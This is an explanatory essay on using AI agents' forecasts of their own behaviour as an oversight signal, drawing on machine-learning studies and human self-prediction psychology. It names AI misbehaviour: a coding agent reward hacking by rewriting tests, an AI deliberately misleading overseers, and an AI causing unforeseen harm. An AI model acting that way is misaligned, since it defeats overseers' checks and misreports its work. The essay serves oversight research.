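# Agents' forecasts of their own actions as a signal for oversight

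## What is an agent's forecast of its own behaviour, and how would an overseer use it?

A self-forecast is an AI system's statement about what it will do or how its task will turn out. A language model will nearly always answer when asked whether it would delete a file without permission, how often it would give in to a user who pushes back, or whether the program it is about to write will work. These answers matter for oversight, which means checking what AI systems do and stopping them where necessary, because an overseer can later compare them with what happened.

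Most of the systems discussed here are agents. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop. The developer Simon Willison uses nearly the same definition and adds that the loop serves a goal and has an end. A tool is a command that reads a file, runs a program or searches the web. The model picks a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model picks the next one. Many models also work through the problem in writing before they act, and an overseer can often read this reasoning. Developers adjust a model's habits by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Training that rewards results can also teach reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task through a shortcut the task's designers did not intend.

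Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a function that is failing a test of whether it converts dates correctly. Before it starts, the agent predicts that it will edit two files and leave the tests alone, and it gives itself an 80% chance of success. The prediction about the tests matters because the quickest way to make a failing test pass is to rewrite the test, which would be a reward hack.

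### Four kinds of forecast

An overseer would have to check the parts of that statement in different ways. The 80% is an outcome forecast, a forecast of whether the task will succeed or what the action will cause. To check it, the overseer needs the finished repair and a trustworthy way to judge whether the repair is good. Even then, a single case shows very little, because an honest 80% forecast is compatible with failure. The overseer has to test outcome forecasts over many cases.

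An overseer can tell from the log of one run whether the agent kept its promise about the tests on that run. A company that plans to use the agent every day wants to know how often it would break the promise over a hundred such jobs. A prediction of how often is called a rate forecast, and checking it requires running the jobs many times and counting the broken promises.

An agent's statement about which file to edit can be an announced action or an answer forecast, depending on when the agent makes it. If the agent is already working and writes that it will now open the date-conversion file and change it, that is an announced action, and the overseer can check it against the next entry in the log. The overseer can also ask a model that is not working on anything, "If someone showed you this error report and asked which file to edit first, which would you name?" The reply is an answer forecast,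 a forecast of the model's response to one particular prompt. To check it, the overseer sends that prompt to a fresh copy of the model and compares the two answers. This check takes very little compute and can be repeated thousands of times, so answer forecasts are a convenient place to test for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an equally informed outside observer lacks.

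An agent's forecast of its own behaviour may be about a different run of the same model. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity they study as the probability that an agent built on the same underlying model as the forecaster will succeed, given the information the forecaster has at the time. The run that makes the forecast and the run that does the work can have different instructions and see different files. When an agent announces an action before taking it, however, the same run makes the statement and takes the action.

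### What an overseer could do with one

One use of forecasts is to replace tests that nobody can run. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) starts from this use. Behavioural tests cover a small fraction of the situations a deployed model may meet, and long jobs that involve tools and several parties are hard to stage and to measure faithfully. The company in the example can run a hundred date repairs on a spare machine, but it cannot easily stage a payment system failure in which the agent has access to the live customer records. It could instead ask the agent what it would do. Any trust in the answer has to rest on the agent's forecasts about situations the company could test. The company must also assume that accuracy in those situations carries over to the ones it can't test, and that assumption is weakest where the company most needs it.

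A forecast can also serve as a check before an action. Kaddour and colleagues describe three points in a coding task when an agent could estimate its chance of success. An estimate before the work starts could keep a team from spending money on a job the agent will fail. Estimates at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through could trigger an early stop or a call to a human. An estimate on the finished repair could determine whether a human reviews it or it goes straight into the product. They add that this last use becomes dangerous if the estimates are poor. A faulty repair would skip review whenever the agent was confident in it.

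The overseer's remaining use for the forecast is to compare it with the log afterwards. Suppose the agent said it would edit two files and no tests, but the log shows that it also edited a third file, the test file. This measured difference between a self-forecast and what then happened is called a forecast-outcome gap. A gap can come from an honest mistake or a change of circumstances as well as from misconduct, so the overseer can use it to decide where to look but not to conclude that the agent misbehaved. The comparison needs a log that the agent cannot edit and a forecast specific enough to be wrong. "I will fix the bug carefully" is too vague. The agent does not have to be a good forecaster in general, as long as gaps on ordinary jobs are rare enough for a person to look into each one.

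### How to score forecasts

Researchers score forecasts with several measures, and a forecaster can do well on one and badly on another. The invented figures below illustrate this. An agent takes on six kinds of repair job. For each kind, it forecasts its chance of success on one job and the share of such jobs in which it would edit the tests. The overseer then checks whether that one repair succeeded and, separately, runs each kind of job a hundred times to measure how often the agent edits the tests.

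| Kind of repair | Forecast chance of success | Result | Forecast rate of editing tests | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt message | 90% | fixed | 0% | 10% |
| Missing library | 90% | fixed | 0% | 20% |
| Rounding error | 80% | fixed | 5% | 20% |
| Date conversion | 80% | not fixed | 5% | 30% |
| Timing fault | 70% | not fixed | 10% | 30% |
| Memory leak | 70% | not fixed | 10% | 40% |

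Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The agent fixed both of the jobs it gave a 90% chance, one of the two it gave 80%, and neither of the two it gave 70%. The gaps between stated probability and frequency are 10, 30 and 70 points, and their average, about 37 points, is the expected calibration error (ECE). The agent is badly overconfident overall, since it claimed an average of 80% and succeeded half the time.

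Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The agent's three successes and three failures make nine pairs. It ranks eight of them correctly and ties on one, the rounding error against the date conversion, so its AUROC is 8.5/9, or 0.94, which is high even though the agent is badly overconfident.

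The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, and lower is better. For the six jobs, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.49, so the score is 0.28.

Now consider a second forecaster that gives every job a 50% chance of success. Half the jobs succeed, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie, so it can't help an overseer choose which repair to review. Its Brier score is still 0.25, better than the agent's 0.28, so anyone who compared the two on calibration or Brier score alone would choose the second forecaster.

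The agent's miscalibration is also much easier to correct. An overseer who has seen its record can read 90% as "nearly certain", 80% as "even odds" and 70% as "probably not". Replacing those forecasts with 100%, 50% and 0% eliminates the calibration error on these six jobs and lowers the Brier score to 0.08. The AUROC stays at 0.94 because the order of the jobs has not changed. Six jobs are far too few to fit such a correction for real use. Relabelling can't make a constant forecast of 50% rank the jobs, because every job would still get the same number.

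Something close to the useless forecaster has been observed in practice. Kaddour and colleagues asked a reviewer built on GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, to judge finished repairs by the same model. It gave an average success chance of 73%, but 35% of the repairs worked. A standard statistical rescaling reduced the calibration error of its estimates from 0.42 to 0.01. This kind of rescaling doesn't change how the estimates rank the repairs, and their AUROC was 0.58. With 100 tasks, the uncertainty range around that figure was 0.46 to 0.70, which includes 0.5, the chance level, so the ranking may have been no better than chance.

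Rate forecasts need a different measure, because the overseer compares them with a frequency rather than a yes or no. Blandfort and Pawar call each situation in which they measure a rate a condition. In their test of whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, each school or university subject is one condition. Their main score is the Pearson correlation between forecast and measured rates across conditions. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the forecasts are higher in conditions where the behaviour is more common. In the table, the forecast rates average 5% and the measured rates 25%. Multiplying each forecast's difference from its average by the matching measured rate's difference from its own average gives products that sum to 200. Dividing that sum by the square root of 100 × 550, the two sums of squared differences, gives a correlation of 0.85.

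The agent predicts fairly well which repairs will lead it to edit the tests, but it understates how often it does so by 20 points on average. Correlation doesn't measure this understatement, so Blandfort and Pawar also report the average error and its direction. They assign a correlation of zero to a forecaster that gives the same rate for every condition, because it doesn't rank the conditions. For each model and test, they also estimate the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach given the noise in the measured rates. Without that ceiling, a low correlation could mean either that the forecasts were bad or that there was nothing stable to forecast.

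The measure that matters depends on how the overseer uses the forecasts. To send the riskiest tenth of repairs to a human, the overseer only needs discrimination, meaning forecasts that rank the repairs by risk. Deciding whether an agent is safe enough to deploy requires the stated rate to be close to the true one, because a stated rate of 5% and a true rate of 25% may lead to opposite decisions, however good the ranking.

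### Where the proposal comes from

Modern work on this begins with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic. The researchers first had models answer a question and then judge whether the answer was true. They then took on the harder problem of predicting, before any answer existed, whether the model would get the question right. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and trained it to predict the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. The forecasts also responded sensibly to context. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the model gave an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The forecast rose to 78% when an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

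Results were more mixed on kinds of task outside the forecaster's training. A forecaster trained only on trivia scored an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic and 0.687 on writing short programs, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic (0.194 against 0.164). On arithmetic, it was good at separating the problems the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but the probabilities it assigned were poorly calibrated.

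Two features of that study limit what we can conclude from it about agents. The researchers read the forecast as a number from an extra output they had attached to the model, while an overseer of an agent usually gets a sentence. And a model might do well simply by learning which questions are hard for everybody. Kadavath and colleagues raised that worry, and when they compared two models with different training data, they found only slight evidence of knowledge specific to each. Forecasts given in words can also be inconsistent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that could name lignite as the brown, fibrous kind of coal, but said it didn't know when the same question began by asking whether it knew the answer. Fine-tuning removed the inconsistency in that case.

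Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed a general method for checking such statements. They wanted to know whether AI systems have experiences or desires, which nobody can verify from outside. Their method is to train models on questions about themselves that have known answers, test them on whole categories of question left out of the training, and only then give some weight to their answers to questions that can't be checked. The training questions include how the model would respond to a given question (an answer forecast) and whether it could perform a given task in a given environment (an outcome forecast). The plan has the same structure and the same weak point as using forecasts in place of tests. Perez and Long were not confident that it would work.

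The simplest version is to ask the AI whether people will like what it is about to do. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suggested this in a comment on johnswentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), which argues that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity as a side effect of some large project without ever having a hostile thought for an overseer to catch. Shlegeris replied that overseers could ask the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether they would be happy with the outcomes of the action it had just proposed. He thought an AI would be able to answer such questions correctly well before it was powerful enough to do that kind of damage. A wrong answer would then probably be deliberate, in which case the AI would have thoughts about deception that other tools might detect.

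johnswentworth answered, in part, that nobody knows how to train a model to take such a question literally, look up the answer in its own picture of the world and report it. The model may instead produce text that usually follows the question. Another commenter objected that the same doubt should apply to any hard request, such as a design for a fusion generator. A third replied that the generator is the easier case, because training can reward measurable output, and no instrument measures whether people will be happy with the result. Similarly, in the coding example, an overseer can record whether the test passes, but whether the company will be glad of the repair in a year's time is much harder to score and therefore harder to train for.

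The other objection, which applies even if every answer is honest, is that overseers will not think of every question they need to ask. Suppose the agent repairs the date conversion by changing a setting that other programs share, and the change also makes expired passwords valid again. The overseer asks whether the test will pass and whether the agent will leave the tests alone. The agent truthfully answers yes to both, but the overseer has not asked about passwords. A catch-all question about happiness would not solve this, johnswentworth argued, because people can be content with an action whose bad effects they never notice. Asking the AI which questions to ask fails too, since the overseer would have to know already what belongs on the list to judge it. A commenter in the same discussion added that the AI itself may not foresee the harm, in which case its sincere reassurance would be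 wrong.

How much this matters depends on how much more the agent understands than the overseer does. For routine coding work, the main hazards are familiar (altered tests, deleted data, leaked passwords), and an overseer can ask a standard list of questions about them with little effort. According to johnswentworth, the trouble starts with systems only slightly more capable than the people who question them.

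## How well do people explain and predict their own behaviour?

Psychologists have long compared people's accounts of themselves with their conduct. Their experiments test people's ability to explain a past act (why did you buy that coat?) and, separately, to predict a future one (will you give to the collection tomorrow?). A person can do either without the other. For example, a man who has ordered fish on every visit to a restaurant can predict his next order from that record without knowing why he likes fish, while knowing why he lost his temper last week may not help him predict whether he will lose it next week.

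A self-forecast requires only prediction, but research on explanation is still relevant because it examines how much people can observe of the causes of their own behaviour. It also produced a standard test of privileged access, which is whether a person's report about themselves is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

### Reasons for a past act

The modern case against introspection comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their experiments, which they presented as a consumer survey, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and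 almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the target word rose from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third said the pairs had influenced them, but these reports matched the real effects poorly. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than had probably been affected.

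People also reported being influenced by things that hadn't affected them. A power saw running in the hall made no detectable difference to students' ratings of a film, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people have to give a reason for a choice, they work out what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that, rather than remembering how they decided. This may feel like introspection. If so, people will often be right, because the plausible cause is often the real one, but an outsider with the same common-sense theories should be right just as often.

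Nisbett and Bellows tested that last claim. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file predicted how such details would affect their own ratings. For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the details' actual effects at 0.94, and the observers' predictions at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about equally badly. The two groups' answers correlated with each other at between 0.77 and 0.99 across the four qualities.

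Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than a report by an observer who has a general description of the situation. For example, a reader may correctly report that a good degree made an applicant seem intelligent, but this isn't evidence of self-awareness if an observer would guess the same.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their experiments. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people turned out to be no better than their subjects'. The hidden influence may have been one cause among several, so a student who credited the brand's fame may have been partly right. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that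 people supposedly can't report. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, the critics found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own processes.

More dramatic evidence comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech. Each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. Michael Gazzaniga, who helped begin this research in the 1960s, described the best-known test in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a snow scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a bird's foot to the left, and asked him to point to matching pictures. His left hand chose a shovel and his right hand a chicken. When they asked why his left hand was pointing to the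 shovel, he answered at once that one needs a shovel to clean out a chicken shed, although his speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow. Gazzaniga and LeDoux called this ability to explain the interpreter. *A little history goes a long way* describes another test, in which experimenters flashed the command "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient stood up and explained that he had needed to stretch.

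These are the clearest examples of confabulation, a sincere but invented account of one's own reasons. The experimenters knew the real cause because they had supplied it, and they had good grounds for thinking that the speaking half of the brain did not. Those grounds are somewhat weaker than textbooks suggest. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) points out that the field depends on a small group of patients who differ from one another, and reports that patients can detect a flash anywhere in the visual field and say where it was. A patient who claimed to have seen nothing may have meant that he couldn't name it. But the speaking half would have needed to identify the snow scene to give the right explanation, and most patients can't compare the shape or identity of objects across the two halves of the visual field.

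In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues looked for the same thing in healthy people. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the one they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure. Most explained a choice they had not made.

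Some of their reasons fit only the wrong photograph, as when a person who had chosen a blonde woman said it was for her dark hair. Others fit only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn face said they had picked her for her smile. Raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which followed a swap, and found no difference between explanations given after a swap and those given without one. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

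### Replies to the pessimists

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that the participants had known more about their choices than a quick "why?" could reveal. They repeated the experiment with 30 people and three swaps each. After two of the swaps, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other, the experimenter handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the participant for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them turn it over. The interviewer asked them to think back to the moment they saw the two faces and describe what they looked at first, what they looked at next and how they knew they had decided. The interviewer never asked why, because that question prompts people to justify themselves.

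Participants detected 80% of the swaps after the long interview (20 of 25) and 33% without it (16 of 48). The interviewer knew which photographs were false, although the researchers recorded the interviews to check that the questions contained no hints about the faces. A more serious weakness is that someone who has spent half an hour recalling a face will remember it better and is more likely to object to the wrong one. Detecting the swap shows that they know which face they chose, but their account of why they chose it could still be wrong. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests testing this more directly by training people to attend to their own thinking, then measuring whether the weight they say they gave each factor comes closer to the weight their choices reveal.

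*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) questions whether people fail to notice the swaps at all. Researchers had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapped eight of the choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the experimenters later revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been false, participants identified 84%, with few false alarms. The first swap gives the fairest comparison, because nobody was suspicious yet. Ten people objected to it, but 31 could pick it out afterwards. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they did not mention.

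Ten of the 41 participants never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for those pictures anyway. If they noticed the swap and played along, they were inventing reasons they didn't believe, rather than confabulating.

The result was weaker when the researchers used black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original materials. The 23 people in that experiment objected to 60% of the swaps, and afterwards they could identify only 29% of those they had let pass. Some people probably do miss swaps between similar-looking options. Trust in the experimenter also affects whether people object. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found that participants were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Other teams have produced choice blindness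 with sounds, textures, tastes and smells, so the low rate of objections is well replicated, but researchers disagree about how often a person who doesn't object has failed to notice.

The best evidence that people can report how they make decisions comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films, that differed on nine attributes such as size or the quality of the plot. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these stated weights with the weights that best explained each person's actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes and 0.57 with films. Around half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding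 them lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82.

Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's own test. They showed each decider's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The deciders weren't paid for accuracy, but their average correlation was still 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. The observers had seen all 100 choices, so the deciders can't have been relying only on common sense or on what they remembered of their own behaviour. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes, and the senior faculty among them predicted 0.32.

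This finding is compatible with the stockings experiment, because Morris and colleagues asked about nine visible attributes that were all sensible reasons for choosing a home. They also told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and they didn't ask whether people favoured the home on the right of the screen. People seem able to report the considerations they weighed, and to do so better than an observer can, but they are much worse at reporting influences they never thought of as reasons. Accuracy also varied widely between people, from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured, including people's own ratings of their insight, explained who would do well.

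### Forecasts of one's own conduct

In the best-known failure of behavioural forecasting, people underestimated how many others would obey an experimenter. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment in which 40 men were ordered to give another man stronger and stronger electric shocks in what they believed was a study of learning. The other man was an accomplice and received no shocks. Of the 40, 26 continued to the highest switch on the machine. According to Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience*, nearly all of the psychiatrists, students and other adults who were asked for predictions thought that virtually everyone would refuse. The psychiatrists expected 4% to reach 300 volts and about one person in a thousand to reach the highest switch.

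Besides collecting those forecasts about other people, Milgram asked 110 people what they would do themselves. All of them expected to break off, he reported in his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*. In a more recent study (abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation), 414 adults read a first-person account of the experiment and forecast both their own behaviour and that of the average person. They underestimated obedience in general, and expected more defiance from themselves than from others. Telling half of them that 65% of the original participants obeyed to the end made no significant difference to their forecasts for themselves.

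Researchers have largely replicated the obedience Milgram found. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped the procedure at 150 volts for ethical reasons and found that 70% of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% at the same point in a comparable version of Milgram's experiment. How to interpret the obedience is more controversial. Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed Milgram's records and found that participants who believed the shocks were painful were less likely to obey. If many participants suspected a trick, they were in a different situation from the one the forecasters imagined, which had a real victim. That would make the forecasts look worse than they were.

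Everyday generosity doesn't have this problem. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) investigated whether most people think they are kinder than average because they are too cynical about others or because they overrate themselves. They asked students to predict their own behaviour and that of their peers, then compared both predictions with what students did.

| Behaviour | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for peers | What students did |
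|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil at a charity sale | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a game for money | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Giving part of a $5 fee to charity | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 |

The students' forecasts for their peers were somewhat too high, but in each case much closer to the truth than their forecasts for themselves. In further experiments, Epley and Dunning told participants how often other people in a group had actually behaved a certain way (the base rate). Participants used this information to revise their forecasts for others but largely ignored it when forecasting their own behaviour.

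*The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (Epley and Dunning, 2006) changes how the table should be read. Self-forecasts were again too flattering on average, but they were better than peers' forecasts at separating people who would do the good deed from those who wouldn't. In forecast-scoring terms, self-knowledge made calibration worse but discrimination better. The students knew something about themselves that their peers did not, but they used it to adjust a starting estimate that was far too high.

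*Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism* (Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues, 2009) reports a more serious moral test. Participants, none of whom was Black, sat in a room with two actors, one Black and one white. The Black man bumped the white man's knee on his way out, and in some versions the white man then made a racist remark. Afterwards, participants chose one of the two men as a partner for a task. Of the people who only read about the scene or watched it on video, 17% expected to choose the white man after a racist remark, but 63% of those in the room chose him. The forecasters also expected to be very upset, while the people in the room reported little distress. Different people made the forecasts and the choices, so forecasting could not have influenced the behaviour.

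Forecasts about finishing a piece of work are outcome forecasts, and researchers have studied them separately. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when one knows that similar tasks have overrun. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. The average forecast was 34 days, but the average actual time was about 56, and about 30% of the students finished by the date they had thought most likely. When they assumed that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, their forecasts averaged 49 days, still about a week too early.

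The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, is well supported for large projects. For very short tasks, people often overestimate the time needed, as Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012) found in their review of time estimates, *From Origami to Software Development*.

When people say what they will do, they are usually stating an intention, and intentions are a weaker guide to action than they feel. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 tests from experiments that had changed people's intentions. It included only experiments because people with strong intentions may differ from others in many ways. On average, the experiments shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so changing intentions did change behaviour, but only about half as much. Intentions had less effect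 when people lacked control over the behaviour and when habit could take over.

### When people do better than they forecast

People often make flattering forecasts of their own behaviour, but they sometimes behave better than they predict. Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, gave students a mathematics test on a computer with a supposed fault that let them see the answers. Other students read a description of the test and forecast how much they would cheat. The test-takers cheated less than the forecasters expected. They also showed stronger physical signs of arousal, such as changes in heart activity, which statistically accounted for part of their restraint.

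Teper and colleagues found the same direction of error in a further experiment in 2015. This time they gave some forecasters false feedback suggesting that their bodies were highly aroused, and those people's forecasts came closer to how test-takers behaved. Teper's forecasters had apparently underestimated how much they would feel, whereas Kawakami's participants had overestimated it. In both experiments, people misjudged how an imagined situation would affect them, but the direction of the mistake depended on the situation, so a general rule that people overrate their own virtue doesn't explain both results.

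Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, studied something closer to a rate forecast. They asked people how often they did ordinary things, such as talking to others, and asked their friends, relatives and partners the same questions about them. The participants then wore a small device that recorded snippets of sound over four days, and the researchers counted the behaviours in the recordings. Self-ratings and ratings by close others were about equally accurate overall. For many behaviours, the two together predicted better than either alone because each added information the other lacked.

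People had displayed the habits in Vazire and Mehl's data thousands of times, and most of these habits carried little moral weight. Milgram's forecasters had to imagine a situation unlike any they had been in, and the behaviour in question was shameful. Accuracy also varied widely between behaviours in Vazire and Mehl's data. Anyone deciding how far to trust a self-forecast should therefore ask whether the forecaster has a long record of the behaviour and whether one of the possible answers would be embarrassing.

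### Why self-forecasts go wrong

The usual explanation is that people forecast their own behaviour from their intentions and self-image. A student who wonders whether she will buy a daffodil finds that she approves of the charity and intends to buy one. She doesn't consider that it may rain, that she may have no cash, or that fewer than half of students buy one in a typical year. She can't inspect a classmate's intentions in the same way, so she predicts his behaviour from what people generally do.

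Several findings support parts of this account. Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked some participants to think aloud while forecasting when they would finish a task. The participants talked mostly about their plans and seldom about how long similar work had taken them before. When the researchers told people to connect those past experiences with the forecast, their forecasts were no longer too optimistic. People also discounted past delays by blaming them on unusual events that would not happen again. *Self-Predictions Overweight Strength of Current Intentions* (Koehler and Poon, 2006) argues more generally that people give too little weight to whatever may come between an intention and an act. Webb and Sheeran's figures fit this view, because people who forecast only from the strength of their intentions will expect to act more often than they do.

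Milgram thought the same gap existed in his laboratory. He wrote that many participants felt they ought to stop but "were unable to translate this conviction into action" (quoted in Blass, 1999). If so, a forecast that they would refuse could have been an honest and accurate statement of their values. It failed as a forecast because it left out the experimenter who stood nearby and told them to continue.

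Researchers disagree about whether people neglect the situation only when predicting their own behaviour. In *Considering the Situation*, Balcetis and Dunning (2013) found that people took the situation into account when predicting what others would do but ignored it when predicting their own behaviour. Earlier evidence suggests that people also neglect it when predicting others. Bibb Latané and John Darley showed in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. Nisbett and Wilson recount that participants in those experiments denied that the bystanders had influenced them, and that people who only heard the experiments described predicted that bystanders would not affect them or anyone else. Milgram's psychiatrists made a similar mistake about strangers. People may predict other people's behaviour better than their own mainly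 when it is familiar enough that they roughly know the base rate, as with charity sales.

### What to expect of any self-forecaster

If an AI agent forecasts as people do, its self-forecasts will probably be flattering on average, understating how often it would edit a test or give in to a pushy user and overstating its chance of success. In people, self-esteem probably contributes to this bias. A language model could acquire it from training on a great deal of text about how a good assistant behaves and relatively little about how often the model itself falls short. The experiments on cheating show that the error can also be in the opposite direction, so an overseer has to measure its direction for each kind of behaviour.

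The agent is also likely to make poor use of base rates. An experimenter can test this by telling it how often it has edited tests on earlier jobs and then asking for a new forecast. A good forecaster would move most of the way towards that figure unless it could point to something different about the new job. People in the obedience and charity studies hardly changed their forecasts. In Buehler, Griffin and Ross's research, telling students to connect past experience with their forecast removed the bias in their predictions of when they would finish a short computer assignment. An overseer could easily give an agent a similar instruction.

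The remaining prediction is that the agent will judge others better than itself. A control called a generic-agent question tests this by asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If the human pattern carries over, the agent's answer about agents in general will be closer to its own measured rate than its answer about itself is. The human evidence for this pattern is less consistent than the evidence for the flattering bias. Milgram's forecasters were badly wrong about other people, and observers in Buehler, Griffin and Ross's research overestimated how long others would take. Epley and Dunning's later experiments also suggest that the result will depend on how the answers are scored. The generic answers could be closer to the measured rates on average, while the agent's answers about itself could rank the risky jobs better.

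## Can a language model predict its own answer to a given prompt?

A model's prediction of its own answer is easy to check, but a correct prediction doesn't prove that the model knows anything special about itself. A model can correctly predict that it would name Paris as the capital of France, since nearly every model would. To test for such privileged access, researchers need to compare the model's predictions with those of an informed outsider, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports about themselves with observers' guesses.

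### The M1/M2 test

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that much of the later work copies or criticises. The test compares how well a model, M1, predicts its own answers with how well a different model, M2, predicts them after training on a record of M1's answers.

The researchers first gave a model many short prompts and recorded its answers. They then trained it on 30,000 examples to answer questions about its own answers, producing M1. Because this training slightly changes how a model responds to ordinary prompts, they recorded M1's answers again and trained a second model, M2, on that record, with the same number and mix of examples. Finally, they asked both models to forecast M1's answers to kinds of prompt that were not in the training, and ran M1 on those prompts to get the true answers. If M1's forecasts draw only on information available in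 the record of its answers, M2 should forecast those answers just as well.

In one item, M1 continues the prompt "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it what the second character of its output would be if it received this prompt. The correct answer is "i". Knowing history helps little, because many continuations would be sensible. If M2 would have written "Great Depression" itself, it has to avoid answering "r" and work out from M1's record what M1 would write.

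The question is about one letter because a model could reproduce its whole answer by ignoring the word "suppose" and responding to the prompt. The models also had to reply immediately, without written reasoning, so M1 could not draft its answer first. The models were trained on sentences of this kind. In one of the matching tests, they had to predict the second letter of the next animal in a sequence.

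Before training, the models' forecasts were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. After training, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B forecast its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was more capable overall, reached only 31.8% after training on a record of Llama's answers. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so a difference in general ability can't explain a model's advantage in forecasting itself. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The advantage was only 0.8 points in the older GPT-3.5, and even the best self-forecasters were wrong more than half the time.

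M1's predictions also partly reflected how likely its other answers were. Suppose a model continues an animal sequence with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect forecaster of the answer's second letter would say "a" 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so they gave no information about these percentages. Even so, training Llama on its own answers reduced the average error in its predicted percentages on the animal sequences from 23.0 points to 8.7. Another model trained on the same answers had an average error of 21.3 points.

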